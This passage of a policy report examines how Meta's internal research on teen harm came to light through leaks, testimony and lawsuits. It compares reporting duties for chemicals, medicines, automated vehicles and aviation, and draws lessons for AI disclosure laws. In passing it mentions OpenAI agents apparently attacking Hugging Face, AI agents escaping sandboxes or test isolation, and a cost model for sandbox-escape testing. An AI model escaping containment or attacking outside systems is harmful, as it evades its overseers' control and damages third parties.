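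The public learned of this in November 2025 from *Plaintiffs' Corrected Omnibus Opposition to Defendants' Motions for Summary Judgment* (2025), a brief of more than 200 pages by lawyers for six school districts. The lawyers wanted a judge to send their case to a jury, so they had good reason to choose the most damaging quotations. By their account, some Meta staff wrote that the "existing media narrative" about the company had tainted the findings, while others privately defended the results. One employee compared keeping quiet to the conduct of tobacco companies.

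Meta's spokesman Andy Stone said the study had found only that people who thought Facebook was bad for them felt better when they stopped using it, which is an expectation effect. In a drug trial, researchers can give some patients a dummy pill so that nobody knows who is taking the drug, but people always know whether they have given up Facebook. Legal Reader quotes Stone as saying that Meta designed the study to overcome this problem, ran a pilot to test its methods, and stopped because they did not work.

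The explanation is plausible and would be a respectable reason to abandon a study, but outside researchers have published similar experiments despite the same weakness. In 2020 the economist Hunt Allcott and colleagues reported that paying people to leave Facebook for four weeks slightly improved their wellbeing. In a later and much larger experiment, which Meta helped to run around the 2020 election, people who left Facebook or Instagram for six weeks also felt slightly better. So the direction of Mercury's result was credible, though a one-week pilot is weak evidence of how large any effect is or how long it lasts.

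These published studies make it harder to claim that Meta hid a unique discovery, but they do not settle whether it answered officials honestly. Reuters' *Meta buried 'causal' evidence of social media harm, US court filings allege* reports the school districts' allegation that Meta told Congress it could not quantify whether its products harmed teenage girls. That answer may have been sincere if Meta thought the pilot worthless, but a fuller answer would have mentioned the pilot and explained what was wrong with it.

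### Research on virtual reality

On 9 September 2025 two former Meta researchers, Jason Sattizahn and Cayce Savage, told a Senate subcommittee that company lawyers had restricted research on children's safety in virtual reality. They were among a group of current and former employees who had given Congress internal documents. Tech Oversight, which campaigns against large technology companies, summarises the claims in its newsletter *Google's Slap on the Wrist, New Meta Whistleblowers Make Waves*. After Haugen's leak, staff were allegedly told to use lawyer-client privilege to keep sensitive research secret, and researchers to avoid phrases such as "violates the law".

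The most specific allegation concerned an interview with a family in Germany. A teenage boy told Meta's researchers that adults in virtual reality had sexually propositioned his younger brother, who was under ten. Sattizahn said a manager ordered the team to delete the recording and the written record of what the boy said.

Meta called the claims nonsense built on selectively leaked documents. It said it had approved nearly 180 studies related to virtual reality since the start of 2022, some on young people's safety. It also said that privacy law requires companies to delete any data about children under 13 that they collected without a parent's consent.

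Although Meta approved 180 studies, lawyers could still have narrowed the questions in some of them. The privacy argument is stronger, but it better justifies deleting the child's personal details than deleting all record of a reported danger. An anonymous note that an interviewee had described such an incident would have protected the family and kept the finding.

No court has resolved the dispute. According to the Daily Journal, a legal newspaper, the federal judge in the states' case refused Meta's request for a broad privilege ruling on Sattizahn's testimony but doubted that virtual reality was relevant to claims about social media. A judge in Los Angeles had restricted the testimony in another case.

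### Lawyers' advice about research

The District of Columbia sued Meta under its consumer-protection law in October 2023. Meta produced documents that included four in which researchers discussed advice from the company's lawyers. The District's lawyers saw that these might be privileged and alerted Meta, which took the four documents back. The District then asked Judge Yvonne Williams to rule that Meta could not withhold them.

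The D.C. Superior Court's *Order Granting the District's Opposed Motion for an Order Finding No Privilege*, dated 23 October 2025, describes the four documents, which Williams had read in private. In two of them, researchers passed on advice to remove parts of a study showing that Meta knew teenagers were developmentally vulnerable, because government investigators could use them against the company. The third concerned lawyers' efforts to block or redesign research on harm to teenagers' mental health. The fourth recounted advice on a presentation for executives about teenagers' exposure to harmful content. All four dated from November 2022 to July 2023, when Meta was already facing related lawsuits.

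The District made three arguments, and Williams rejected two. She found that Meta's inadequate log of withheld documents did not end its privilege. She also ruled that Meta kept its privilege when an executive publicly denied, in October 2021, that the company commissioned research and then buried it, because the executive had not revealed any legal advice. But she accepted the third argument, that the crime-fraud exception applied. She found probable cause to believe that Meta had followed its lawyers' advice to "obfuscate" its liability in the other lawsuits. She ordered Meta to hand over the documents within seven days, and stressed in a footnote that she had not decided whether Meta committed a crime, fraud or other misconduct.

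Meta called these routine discussions between lawyers and their client and said "no research findings were deleted or destroyed", according to Engadget's *Meta lawyers tried to block internal research showing teen harm, judge rules*.

#### Other judges and the appeal

Two California courts examined the same four documents in January 2026 and let Meta withhold its lawyers' advice. U.S. Chamber of Commerce and NetChoice's *Brief Amici Curiae* (2026), which the two business groups filed in support of Meta, describes the courts' reasoning. The federal court had sworn statements from the employees that they had not destroyed evidence. Williams had declined to consider those statements. The federal court also noted that versions of the research from before and after the lawyers' advice still existed. The Los Angeles court held that advice on what to study, how to describe it and whether to publish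 it is privileged, as long as nobody destroys the research or conceals it in a lawsuit.

The standards of proof differ too, since federal courts in California require more than probable cause. But the main disagreement was over what counts as misconduct. *An Attorney-Client Communication Advising Spoliation is Not Privileged* (Berman, 2026) quotes a federal ruling that identified the alleged wrong as spoliation, the destruction of evidence, whereas Williams required much less for conduct to qualify.

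The business groups argue that her approach would strip protection from ordinary legal work, such as telling an employee not to present a guess as the company's conclusion. The objection is serious because "obfuscation" is a vague test, but their examples are milder than the advice in the first two documents.

Williams refused to reconsider on 5 January 2026, adding that the documents were direct evidence of consumer fraud. Meta asked the District's highest court to intervene, and it declined on 16 July. MLex's *DC Court of Appeals denies Meta petition to keep documents confidential* (2026) quotes the court's view that it could step in only if the record "clearly and indisputably foreclosed" a finding that Meta had used legal advice to further a fraud, so its refusal did not endorse Williams's ruling. The District joined a national settlement with Meta six weeks later, so its courts will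 probably never decide whether Meta used legal advice that way.

Investigators of AI companies will more often face California's rule, since OpenAI and Anthropic are based there. The rule lets them obtain the research, including earlier drafts, but not the lawyers' reasons for changing it. In May, a magistrate judge applied it to a slide deck that Meta's lawyers had wanted changed. Daily Journal's *Judge rejects bid to pierce Meta privilege claims in social media MDL* (2026) reports that the judge protected the lawyers' messages but ordered Meta to produce more versions of the deck. But if a lawyer persuades a team not to start a study, there is no earlier version to produce.

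### The 2026 trials

New Mexico's case against Meta was the first to reach a verdict. The state accused the company of misleading young users about the risks of its platforms. On 24 March 2026 a jury found 75,000 violations of the state's consumer-protection law and imposed the maximum penalty of $5,000 for each, a total of $375 million. The judge had told jurors to count the people under 18 who would not have used the platforms if Meta had properly informed them of the risks.

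After a second phase without a jury, the judge ruled on 6 August that Meta had contributed to a public nuisance. New Mexico's First Judicial District Court's *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026) draws heavily on internal research:

- A 2018 report called features such as autoplay and endless scrolling "addictive-like".
- In a June 2019 test of Instagram's recommendations, teenagers made up 26% of the accounts suggested to adults whom Meta had classed as "groomers".
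- A May 2020 presentation called "Teen Fundamentals", based on nearly 80 of Meta's own product studies, described teenagers as "very vulnerable" because the part of the brain responsible for judgment is still immature.
- An August 2022 presentation reported that 18.3% of teenagers who used Instagram in a given week showed behaviour associated with problematic use.

These documents were strongest as evidence of what Meta knew. The judge relied more on outside experts and public health data to show that social media had damaged teenagers' health. One expert estimated that one in ten New Mexico children aged 11 to 17 had a mental health concern they would not have had without social media. That estimate covered every platform, not just Meta's, and the judge acknowledged that other companies shared responsibility.

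Meta regularly published reports on how much content broke its rules, but the judge found that these did not adequately disclose the risks. Users had trouble finding the reports, and an expert testified that they measured how well Meta detected problems, not how many problems users had. Internal surveys of users produced different results from the reports. Arturo Béjar, a former Meta safety leader, testified in a later trial that young people encountered harm at much higher rates than the company publicly acknowledged (Michigan Public, 2026). An AI developer could similarly make its models look safer by reporting how often its monitors catch misbehaviour without estimating how much they miss.

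A New Mexico judge ordered Meta to pay $567 million into a fund to reduce harm to teenagers. PPC Land's *Meta faces $567 million abatement order over teen harm in New Mexico* reports that he refused the state's request to make the company redesign its recommendation algorithms. PBS's *A New Mexico judge ordered new child safeguards for Meta* reports that he did order warnings and a limit of 90 hours a month for users under 18, but set no deadline, and that Meta plans to appeal.

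In a Los Angeles trial, a young woman claimed that she had become addicted to Instagram and YouTube as a child. On 25 March, the day after the New Mexico verdict, the jury found Meta and YouTube negligent and awarded her $6 million, half of it in punitive damages. Her lawyers had shown jurors another unpublished study, Project MYST, for which Meta and the University of Chicago surveyed 1,000 teenagers and their parents. It found that parental supervision had little association with how well teenagers controlled their use of social media. The finding was awkward for Meta, which promotes parental controls as a remedy, though a survey of this kind can't show that supervision never works.

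#### The states' settlement

The states' own case went to trial in Oakland on 18 August and ended eight days later in a settlement. Meta admitted no wrongdoing but agreed to pay up to $17.1 billion, of which about $12 billion is guaranteed. EPIC, a privacy organisation, notes that the states relied heavily on internal research and messages obtained through discovery.

The settlement also gives the states continuing access to information. According to *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026), an independent auditor will have access to Meta's staff, systems, raw data and internal communications as needed to check compliance. The auditor can report directly to a committee of up to six attorneys general. Meta must produce a plan to correct any serious weakness the auditor finds, but the auditor's recommendations are otherwise not binding.

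Jeff Allen of the Integrity Institute objects that the audit reports will apparently stay confidential, so parents will not see the data. Meta says the settlement will also establish an independent foundation for research on social media, according to IAPP's *Meta, US attorneys general reach multibillion-dollar settlement*. Neither the audits nor the foundation would necessarily reveal an internal study on a subject outside the settlement.

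### What each route produced, and what a filing duty might have added

| Material | Route | Time from the work to public disclosure | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instagram surveys | Leak | About two years | One employee chose what to copy |
| Virtual-reality research | Testimony, with documents | Up to about four years | Meta disputes the account, and some records may be gone |
| Project Mercury | Lawsuit | About five years | The public sees mainly what the plaintiffs' lawyers quoted |
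| Lawyers' advice on research | Lawsuit | Two to three years | The judge described the four documents but did not publish them |

The leak was fastest, but it depended on one employee's willingness to risk a career, and it missed Project Mercury or at least did not bring it to wide attention. Lawsuits gave access to far more of the company's files, but they took years, and most of what Meta handed over stayed confidential between the parties. Witnesses described research that people had deleted or had never been allowed to do, which the files might not show, but testimony is also the easiest kind of evidence to dispute.

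Minnesota's experience with tobacco indexes suggests a confidential quarterly list of studies for AI. Such a list would have worked well for the Instagram surveys. Meta titled one 2019 presentation "Teen Mental Health Deep Dive". An official who saw that title in early 2020 could have ordered Meta to hand over the slides more than a year before Haugen copied them, and would have had the sample sizes and exact questions from the start.

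The official could not have learned from the title "Project Mercury" what the study was about. A useful list would therefore need to give each study's question, method and current status. Mercury would then have appeared in 2020 as a cancelled experiment on whether leaving Facebook improved people's wellbeing. The regulator could have asked for the pilot data while the researchers still remembered the work, and had independent experts judge whether expectation effects really had ruined the results. If the experts disagreed with Meta, the government could have paid for a better study five years before the public heard of the first one.

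A duty to summarise "any assessment", as in SB 53, might not have covered Mercury, because Meta could have argued that an abandoned pilot was not an assessment. Europe's Digital Services Act has required Meta to assess risks to children only since 2023, so it did not apply to the 2019 and 2020 studies.

Even a good list of studies would have left out some evidence. The German interview would have appeared only as part of a larger study, so the law would also have to make companies keep an anonymised record of any serious danger that a participant reports. A list also would not show that a lawyer had asked for a finding to be removed from a report. To find that out, officials would need the right to see earlier drafts, and companies would have to be required to save drafts from the day a study begins. Under the ordinary rules on evidence, the duty to preserve drafts starts only when the company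 expects a lawsuit or an investigation.

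## Reporting duties for chemicals, medicines, vehicles and aviation

American makers of chemicals, medicines and automated vehicles have to tell the government some of what they learn about harm, whereas no law required the tobacco companies in the 1960s or Meta in 2019 to send their research to a government. In aviation, regulators also collect reports by promising not to punish the people who send them.

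### Chemicals

Section 8(d) of the Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 lets the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) name a chemical and order its makers to submit lists and copies of their unpublished health and safety studies. The EPA did this for 16 chemicals in December 2024.

Section 8(e) covers all the chemicals the Act regulates. Without being asked, a company must "immediately" report to the EPA any information that reasonably supports the conclusion that its chemical presents a substantial risk to health or the environment, unless it knows the agency already has that information. EPA guidance sets a limit of 30 days. The Act also denies trade-secret protection to most health and safety studies of chemicals on the market, so the public can often read them.

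The main weakness of section 8(e) is that the company decides whether a finding is serious enough to report. In 1991 the EPA offered to cap penalties for companies that searched their files for findings they should have reported. Companies sent in more than 10,000 studies. DuPont took part but did not submit its most important finding about the chemical PFOA.

DuPont began using PFOA in 1951 at a West Virginia plant that made Teflon products. In 1981 its study of pregnant workers and their babies produced the first direct evidence that PFOA crosses the human placenta. That year it moved female employees away from the chemical but did not tell the EPA, according to the Los Angeles Times' *DuPont Settles Charges That It Hid Toxic Risk Data*. By 1987 it also knew that drinking water in nearby homes exceeded its own safety guideline. In 1997 the EPA asked for "known toxicological information"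 about PFOA under the plant's waste permit, and DuPont left the 1981 results out of its answer.

The EPA finally received them in March 2001 from Robert Bilott, a lawyer who had obtained DuPont's documents through a lawsuit over contaminated water. The agency filed two complaints in 2004. During settlement talks, DuPont sent the agency 41 boxes of documents. The EPA already had most of the documents, but the boxes also contained three unreported rat studies.

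In December 2005 DuPont agreed to pay a $10.25 million penalty for eight alleged violations and spend $6.25 million on environmental projects. EPA (2005) said this was the largest civil administrative penalty it had ever obtained. But in a settlement memo posted online (EPA 2013), the agency's lawyers calculated that the theoretical maximum was $183.8 million for the 1981 results alone, by adding up daily penalties over almost 20 years.

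The lawyers accepted much less because they might have lost two arguments. A judge could have counted only the five years before the complaint, which would have cut the maximum to about $16.6 million. A judge could also have found that the missing data did not directly disrupt the EPA's work, which would have cut it to about $6.1 million. DuPont was ready to argue that the human results merely confirmed animal studies it had already submitted, and it conceded no facts in the settlement.

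The penalty was tiny for a company with annual sales above $25 billion. Even so, the EPA reported that after it filed the first complaint, industry sent significantly more risk information, including material that companies did not have to send.

### Medicines

A company that sells a medicine in the United States must tell the FDA about any serious and unexpected adverse event within 15 days of learning of it. This applies even if the company does not believe the medicine caused the event, and a report is not an admission that it did. The low threshold makes it harder for companies to justify not reporting, but the FDA receives about two million reports a year and has to search them statistically for patterns.

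Doctors need trial results to judge whether a medicine works, because adverse event reports cannot show this. GlaxoSmithKline (GSK) published only some of its trial results for the antidepressant paroxetine, sold as Paxil in the United States and Seroxat in Britain. New York's attorney general, Eliot Spitzer, sued the company on 2 June 2004, alleging that it had conducted at least five studies of the drug in children and adolescents but published only one (CNN/Money, 2004). The published trial, Study 329, had concluded that paroxetine was safe and effective at ages 12 to 18. In a leaked internal document from 1998, staff had recommended that the company "effectively manage the dissemination" of disappointing results to limit the commercial damage.

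GSK called the charges unfounded but settled in August for $2.5 million. According to CBS News' *Glaxo Settles Paxil Lawsuit*, it agreed to post summaries of all its studies since December 2000 and keep them online for at least ten years. Pink Sheet's *GSK Settles On Paxil Data Disclosure, Will Post Past Study Results* reports that the company also had to post older studies likely to matter to a doctor's judgment.

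The law firm Reed Smith's *Food and Drug Journal* (2005) reports that GSK had given the FDA the results of all its paediatric trials and had presented the available negative and inconclusive ones at medical conventions. If so, the company had informed its regulator while many doctors went on prescribing without the full results. The confidential summaries that AI developers send to California could similarly leave their customers uninformed.

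Britain's medicines regulator did not receive trial data from GSK until May 2003 showing that under-18s who took paroxetine (Seroxat) had a higher risk of suicidal behaviour than those who took a placebo. The regulator spent more than four years investigating whether GSK should have handed over the data sooner, and decided in March 2008 not to prosecute. Paroxetine was not approved for under-18s, and the law did not clearly require companies to report safety findings from trials outside a drug's approved use (Chemist + Druggist, *GSK avoids Seroxat prosecution*). GSK (2008) said it had acted "properly and responsibly". *Seroxat and the suppression of clinical trial data* (McGoey and Jackson, 2009) argues that people had wrongly assumed that drug companies owed the regulator a general duty of candour. The research exemption in Europe's AI Act may leave a similar gap in reporting duties.

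American prosecutors later obtained far larger sums. In 2012 GSK agreed to pay $3 billion to resolve criminal and civil cases, including one over its promotion of Paxil for adolescents. It also pleaded guilty to leaving safety data on its diabetes drug Avandia out of reports to the FDA, and paid about $243 million for that offence.

The published record took even longer to change. Researchers who reanalysed Study 329 in 2015 found paroxetine "ineffective and unsafe" for adolescents, but the journal did not attach an expression of concern to the original paper until 2025, according to Retraction Watch's *Controversial Paxil “Study 329” earns expression of concern after critic sues publisher* (2025).

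#### Trial registries

In September 2004 a group of leading medical journals announced that they would publish only trials that researchers had registered at the start. A 2007 US law made registration compulsory for most drug trials beyond the earliest stage. The company or institution running a trial must register it within 21 days of enrolling the first patient and usually post the results within a year of finishing. It therefore commits to reporting the results before it knows whether they are favorable, and anyone can see if it doesn't post them.

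Officials have enforced the law weakly. Nicholas DeVito and colleagues reported in the *Lancet* in 2020 that only 41% of 4,209 trials had posted results on time, and 64% had posted them either on time or late. The law allowed fines of more than $10,000 a day, but the FDA did not issue its first formal notice of non-compliance until 2021.

A confidential list of AI safety studies could still use the same timing as the registries, with companies adding each study when it begins. The duty should probably cover only substantial studies, because AI researchers run many experiments that last only an afternoon.

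### Automated vehicles

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator, has required reports of crashes involving automated driving since 2021. Its *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) sets out the current rules, which cover self-driving vehicles and cars that steer and control their speed while a human supervises.

A company has five days to report a serious crash on a public road if the automated system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before the crash. A crash is serious if someone dies or goes to hospital, an air bag inflates, or a vehicle strikes a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user. For self-driving vehicles, the company must also report a crash within five days if a vehicle needs towing, and must report many less serious crashes monthly.

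Under the order, the five days begin when a company hears of an alleged crash from any source, even if it has not verified the allegation. The order also covers prototypes, so a company can't leave out a crash just because its vehicle was being tested. Companies may claim confidentiality for only three items: the system's version, whether the vehicle was operating in the conditions it was designed for, and the written narrative. NHTSA publishes the data every month and warns companies that it does not promise to keep the rest confidential.

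This reporting takes the industry fairly little time. NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities; Submission to the Office of Management and Budget* (2026) estimates that roughly 110 companies will submit about 9,600 reports and updates a year, and that each will take two hours to prepare.

#### Cruise's missing 20 feet

On 2 October 2023 a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless car from Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The Cruise car ran over her and stopped. It did not detect that she was underneath, so it tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet.

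Cruise's leaders and more than 100 employees knew about the dragging by the next morning, according to notes by Dan Luu on a law firm's investigation for the company. Cruise's staff did not mention it in a video call with NHTSA that morning. They tried to play a video of the crash, but technical problems cut out the part that showed the dragging. Fortune (2024) quotes the law firm's finding that Cruise preferred to let the "video speak for itself". Cruise sent NHTSA the video that day, but left the dragging out of its written report that afternoon and another report ten days after the crash.

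NHTSA found the omission by watching the video it had requested. A regulator relying only on the written reports would have missed the most important fact about how the car behaved.

Cruise paid three penalties:

- **California's Public Utilities Commission** received $112,500, or $7,500 for each of the 15 days on which Cruise withheld information, according to Claims Journal (2024).
- **NHTSA** received $1.5 million. Cruise also had to submit to at least two years of closer oversight, with reports on miles driven and software updates.
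- **Federal prosecutors** obtained a $500,000 criminal fine. Cruise admitted filing a false record to influence an investigation, and they agreed not to pursue the charge if it met their conditions for three years. U.S. Department of Justice's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation* gives the terms.

Cruise's own investigators had been more lenient and had not concluded that the company intentionally misled regulators, according to OPB's *GM’s driverless car company Cruise is under investigation by several agencies* (2024).

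The penalties came to about $2.1 million, but losing permission to operate cost Cruise far more. California suspended its driverless permits three weeks after the crash, and General Motors stopped funding its robotaxi business in December 2024 after spending more than $10 billion. Under SB 53, AI developers have no permit that California could suspend, so the state has less power over a developer that files a misleading report.

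The order also leaves gaps in the data. In 2026 NHTSA rejected proposals to require reports of near misses, total miles driven and independent checks, partly because these would add to companies' work. Without the mileage, nobody can tell from the reports alone whether one company's cars crash more often than another's. NHTSA looks for unreported crashes in police reports, news stories and consumer complaints. AI regulators would find this harder, because there is no police report when an AI agent escapes inside a company's network, and there may be no outside witness.

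### Aviation and hospitals

The Federal Aviation Administration's (FAA) *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) describes a system that lets pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and others report mistakes to NASA, the space agency, which cannot punish the people reporting. The system is meant to help the FAA learn about mistakes it might otherwise miss. For example, a pilot who briefly flies at the wrong height may be the only one who knows. NASA removes identifying details before analysing the reports, and publishes many of them in a database.

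If the FAA learns of a violation from another source, a pilot who reported it to NASA can usually avoid a fine or a suspended licence, although the violation may still go on record. Four conditions apply:

- The violation was inadvertent.
- It did not involve a crime or an accident, or show that the person was unfit to do the job.
- The FAA has not found the person in violation in the previous five years.
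- The person sent the report within ten days of the violation or of becoming aware of it.

Airlines have separate programmes. Under the FAA's *AC 120-66C* (2020), the agency generally does not take enforcement action against a company that finds its own violation, discloses it and promptly fixes the cause.

Officials do not always use the reports they collect. On 29 January 2025, an Army helicopter and a passenger jet collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing all 67 people aboard. Investigators then found records of 15,214 close encounters between helicopters and commercial planes near the airport from October 2021 to December 2024. Michigan Public (2025) reported that in 85 of these, the aircraft were less than 1,500 feet apart horizontally and less than 200 feet apart vertically. Jennifer Homendy, chair of the National Transportation Safety Board, told FlightGlobal that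 the figures came from a voluntary reporting system that the FAA "could have used any time".

Investigators quoted in the Washington Examiner's *NTSB* said the FAA had largely reviewed such events one at a time to see whether anyone had broken a rule. They also said that air traffic staff feared retaliation. Managers often discouraged reports that made their facility look bad, the investigators said, and a regulator's promise does not protect staff from those managers.

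A 2005 federal law lets American hospitals send their analysis of a medical error to an approved patient safety organisation, and an injured patient who sues generally can't obtain that analysis. The patient can still get the original medical records. Florida's Supreme Court ruled in 2017 that hospitals could not use the federal law to withhold incident records that state law required them to keep.

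Unlike the aviation programme, which mainly protects people, the hospital privilege protects documents, and it has not persuaded staff to report most errors. In 2012, federal inspectors estimated that hospitals' incident systems had captured only 14% of the patient harm in their sample. A similar privilege for AI developers would give them a new reason to withhold incident reviews from investigators like Alabama's.

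### What the AI rules have borrowed

| | Trigger | Protection offered | Penalty | Use of the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemicals | Evidence of substantial risk, or an EPA rule naming the chemical | Little secrecy for health studies | Daily fines; DuPont paid $10.25 million | Assessing and restricting chemicals |
| Medicines | A serious, unexpected adverse event; the start and end of a trial | A report is not an admission of fault | Fines or prosecution; GSK paid about $243 million over Avandia data | Safety warnings; public trial results |
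| Automated vehicles | A crash, even if only alleged | Confidentiality for three items | Up to $27,874 per violation per day, with a cap of about $139 million for a related series | Defect investigations; monthly public data |
| Aviation (voluntary reports) | The reporter's choice | No names, and usually no fine or suspension for an honest mistake | None for staying silent | Finding hazards; a public database |

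SB 53 and the EU's code of practice already have deadlines for reporting incidents and some protection for staff who raise concerns. The code is closer to the vehicle order than SB 53 is, because it requires updates and reasonable suspicion is enough to trigger a report. Its signatories must also look for incidents in outside sources such as police and media reports.

SB 53 has no equivalent of section 8(e). If a developer finds in a test that its model is much more dangerous than expected, but no incident has occurred, it can wait until its next quarterly summary or model release to report the finding. The code is closer to section 8(e), because a signatory must update its report on a model when it has reasonable grounds to believe that its case for accepting the risk no longer holds. But this duty may not cover a model that never reaches the European market.

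A duty like section 8(e) might have required OpenAI to report the alert of 27 June, which came two weeks before its agents attacked Hugging Face. But OpenAI could have argued, as DuPont did, that the information was not significant enough to report. A good rule would therefore name some findings that always count as significant, such as an agent reaching the internet from a test that was supposed to be isolated.

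California also has no equivalent of the EPA's power under section 8(d) to demand unpublished studies, although the European Commission does. SB 53's per-violation penalty is weaker than a daily fine in one respect, because a developer that hid a finding for years could argue that it had committed only one violation.

Neither SB 53 nor the code requires developers to register studies before they know the results, and neither provides for incidents to be published one by one, as NHTSA publishes them.

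There is also no neutral body like NASA where an engineer could report a mistake without risking punishment. If California created one and copied the aviation conditions, it could protect an engineer who accidentally left a test environment connected to the internet and reported it within ten days, but it would not protect a manager who knew about the connection and deliberately let the test continue.

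## Whether forced disclosure makes companies study risks less

A company can hand over only the research it has done. If any finding may reach a regulator or a jury, managers have a reason to cancel a study, or to discuss its results without writing them down. A reporting law that had this effect could leave officials knowing less than before. Economic models show that this can happen, and fear of exposure seems to have changed research at Meta. But there is no good measurement of how a disclosure duty affects safety research at AI companies.

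### Why a duty to disclose can reduce testing

Since 1996, Americans selling older homes have had to tell buyers about any lead paint they know of, but they do not have to test for it. An owner who suspects a problem may therefore prefer not to check.

Polinsky and Shavell (2010), in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, analyse the same choice for companies. In their model, a company does not know how much harm its product will cause but can pay to find out. Customers know the average harm across all companies' products but cannot see whether a particular company has tested. They buy less of anything they expect to be harmful.

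If disclosure is voluntary, a company publishes good results and withholds bad ones. Customers become suspicious of a company that publishes nothing, but they cannot tell whether it is hiding a bad result or never tested. If disclosure is mandatory and the state enforces it, customers can infer that a company that publishes nothing has not tested, so they assume that its product is about average.

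Write π(h) for a company's profit when customers expect harm h. Let a be the average harm, and let s be the higher level of harm that customers assume when a company stays silent under the voluntary rule. The value of a test to the company, before its cost, is then:

- **Mandatory disclosure:** the average of π(h) over all possible results, minus π(a).
- **Voluntary disclosure:** the average of π(h) or π(s), whichever is larger for each result, minus π(s).

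Testing for risks is always worth more to a company when disclosure is voluntary than when it is mandatory, so more companies test. Under voluntary disclosure, a company can withhold a bad result, and it has more to lose by not testing, because customers distrust companies that disclose nothing.

That does not make voluntary disclosure better, because under it customers never see the bad results. Polinsky and Shavell prove that either rule can be better for society, and they found no simple way to tell which one will be. Their economic model also differs from frontier AI in two important ways. It covers only harm to customers, whereas Hugging Face was the victim of an AI model that nobody could buy. It also assumes that a bad result changes who buys the product but never leads the company to fix it.

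Liability can give a company its own reason to test. Under strict liability, a company must pay for all the harm it causes, even when it was careful. According to Bajtelsmit and Thistle's *Liability, Insurance and the Incentive to Obtain Information About Risk*, the main result of Shavell's *Liability and the Incentive to Obtain Information about Risk* (1992) is that such a company will gather the right amount of information and take the right precautions. Polinsky and Shavell find that a duty to disclose makes no difference to testing under strict liability, because customers expect full compensation and ignore the risk. Under a negligence rule, a company pays only if it was careless, so its incentive to test depends heavily on whether courts treat a failure to test as carelessness.

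Insurance can remove a company's incentive to learn about its risks. Bajtelsmit and Thistle show that a company may prefer to stay ignorant and buy insurance, because a test could reveal that it faces unusually high costs. Liability is also limited in practice, since no developer could pay for a catastrophe that killed thousands of people.

### A worked example

Suppose a developer can spend $2 million to test whether its agents can escape from a sandbox. There is a 10% chance that they can. If the company does not find the flaw, it will lose $50 million more on average than a repair would have cost, and outsiders will lose $200 million. (All of these figures are invented.)

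With no duty to disclose, the test is worth 10% of $50 million, or $5 million, to the company. The test costs $2 million, so the company gains $3 million by running it. If the company must report any flaw, and a report costs it $40 million in lost customers, lawsuits and investigations, finding the flaw saves it only $10 million. The test is then worth $1 million, which is less than it costs, so the company does not run it, although the test would have saved the company and outsiders together $23 million on average.

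| Rule | Calculation, in millions | Company's gain from testing |
|---|---|---|
| No duty to disclose | 10% × $50 − $2 | $3 million |
| Duty to disclose, testing optional | 10% × ($50 − $40) − $2 | −$1 million |
| Same duty, but confidential filing cuts the cost of a report to $15 million | 10% × ($50 − $15) − $2 | $1.5 million |
| Same duty, but courts add $30 million on average for a flaw the company should have looked for | 10% × ($50 + $30 − $40) − $2 | $2 million |
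| Same duty, but the law requires the test and skipping it brings an expected fine of $2.5 million | −$1 + $2.5 | $1.5 million |

If testing is optional, this company will test only when reporting a flaw would cost it less than $30 million. If the law requires the test, the expected fine has to exceed the $1 million the company would save by skipping it. A $10 million fine is enough if the company has a one-in-four chance of being caught. A $1 million fine, the maximum for one violation of SB 53, would only make the company indifferent between testing and not testing, even if the state caught every offender.

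The example assumes that the company fixes any flaw it finds. If it would have hidden the flaw and released the model anyway, outsiders would lose nothing when it stopped testing.

### Research at Meta after the 2021 leak

Hughes and Swift (2026) report in *Meta questioned continuing research in light of leaks, US documents show* that Mark Zuckerberg asked his senior managers in September 2021, during the controversy over Frances Haugen's documents, whether the company should stop researching mental health harms to its users. 9to5Mac's *Zuckerberg on why Meta should do less safety research* quotes an email from that year in which he wrote that Apple "doesn't seem to study any of this stuff". His thinking is close to Polinsky and Shavell's reasoning, since a company that has studied nothing has no bad results to leak.

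Zuckerberg publicly pointed to Facebook's research as evidence of good faith. He asked in *Mark Zuckerberg's full response re FB whistleblower testimony* why the company would have created "an industry-leading research program" if it wanted to ignore research.

Facebook kept the programme but restricted who could see the work. The Verge's report, *Meta facebook leak lockdown* (2021), describes an internal research summit at which 10 of 70 approved talks had to pass a second, stricter review. Senior leaders also slowed the internal release of some research. Whistleblower Network News' *Facebook engaged in lobbying in response to whistleblower allegations* reports that the company limited some discussions of research on mental health and radicalisation to staff directly involved.

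Former researchers say the restrictions limited what they could study as well as access. Sattizahn (2025), in *Questions for the Record for Jason Sattizahn*, told senators that lawyers rejected entire studies because it would be "risky" for Meta to have the knowledge. Savage (2025), in *Questions for the Record for Cayce Savage*, describes leading research on young people in virtual reality but never getting permission to study children under 13, although Meta was preparing to lower the minimum age to 10. Savage looked for evidence of harm in public app reviews instead. A letter from the Office of Senator Marsha Blackburn quotes guidance against asking teenagers survey questions that might lead them to discuss dieting or body image.

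Meta disputes this account. It told The Washington Post that lawyers only give advice, that research leaders decide which studies to run, and that the changes after the leak were meant to make research accurate. Savage had also proposed Project Horton, a study of how to determine users' ages, which Meta approved but did not carry out. Meta said it dropped the project because it was already developing parental controls and asking users to confirm their birth dates. Savage replied that the parental tools were already public when Meta approved the study.

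Fear of lawsuits may also have kept information from executives. During the states' trial in August 2026, Instagram's chief executive learned that company lawyers had removed data from a teen-safety presentation before giving it to him, to reduce his "litigation exposure risk". He answered that "this is all news to me", according to Law360's *'News To Me'*. Removing such data is worse than withholding it from a regulator, because the person best placed to fix a problem may not hear about it.

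These accounts make it likely that the leak discouraged some research at Meta, but they don't show how much. The ten talks, one of the few numbers available, measure extra review rather than cancelled work. Meta also counts the virtual-reality studies it approved, but Savage points out that an approved study did not necessarily take place. A useful measure would compare the number, subjects and staffing of sensitive studies before and after September 2021, but Meta has not published one. Some research continued, including the 2022 work on problematic use of Instagram that later helped New Mexico win its case, and Meta had dropped Project Mercury before the leak.

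Meta was reacting to a leak and the bad publicity that followed, and later to lawsuits, not to a reporting law. Law360's *Meta Should Keep Research Internal, Data Whiz Tells Jury* reports a Meta analyst's testimony that the leak showed how people could misinterpret and misrepresent internal research. A confidential filing to a technical office might cause much less alarm.

### Signs of restraint at AI companies

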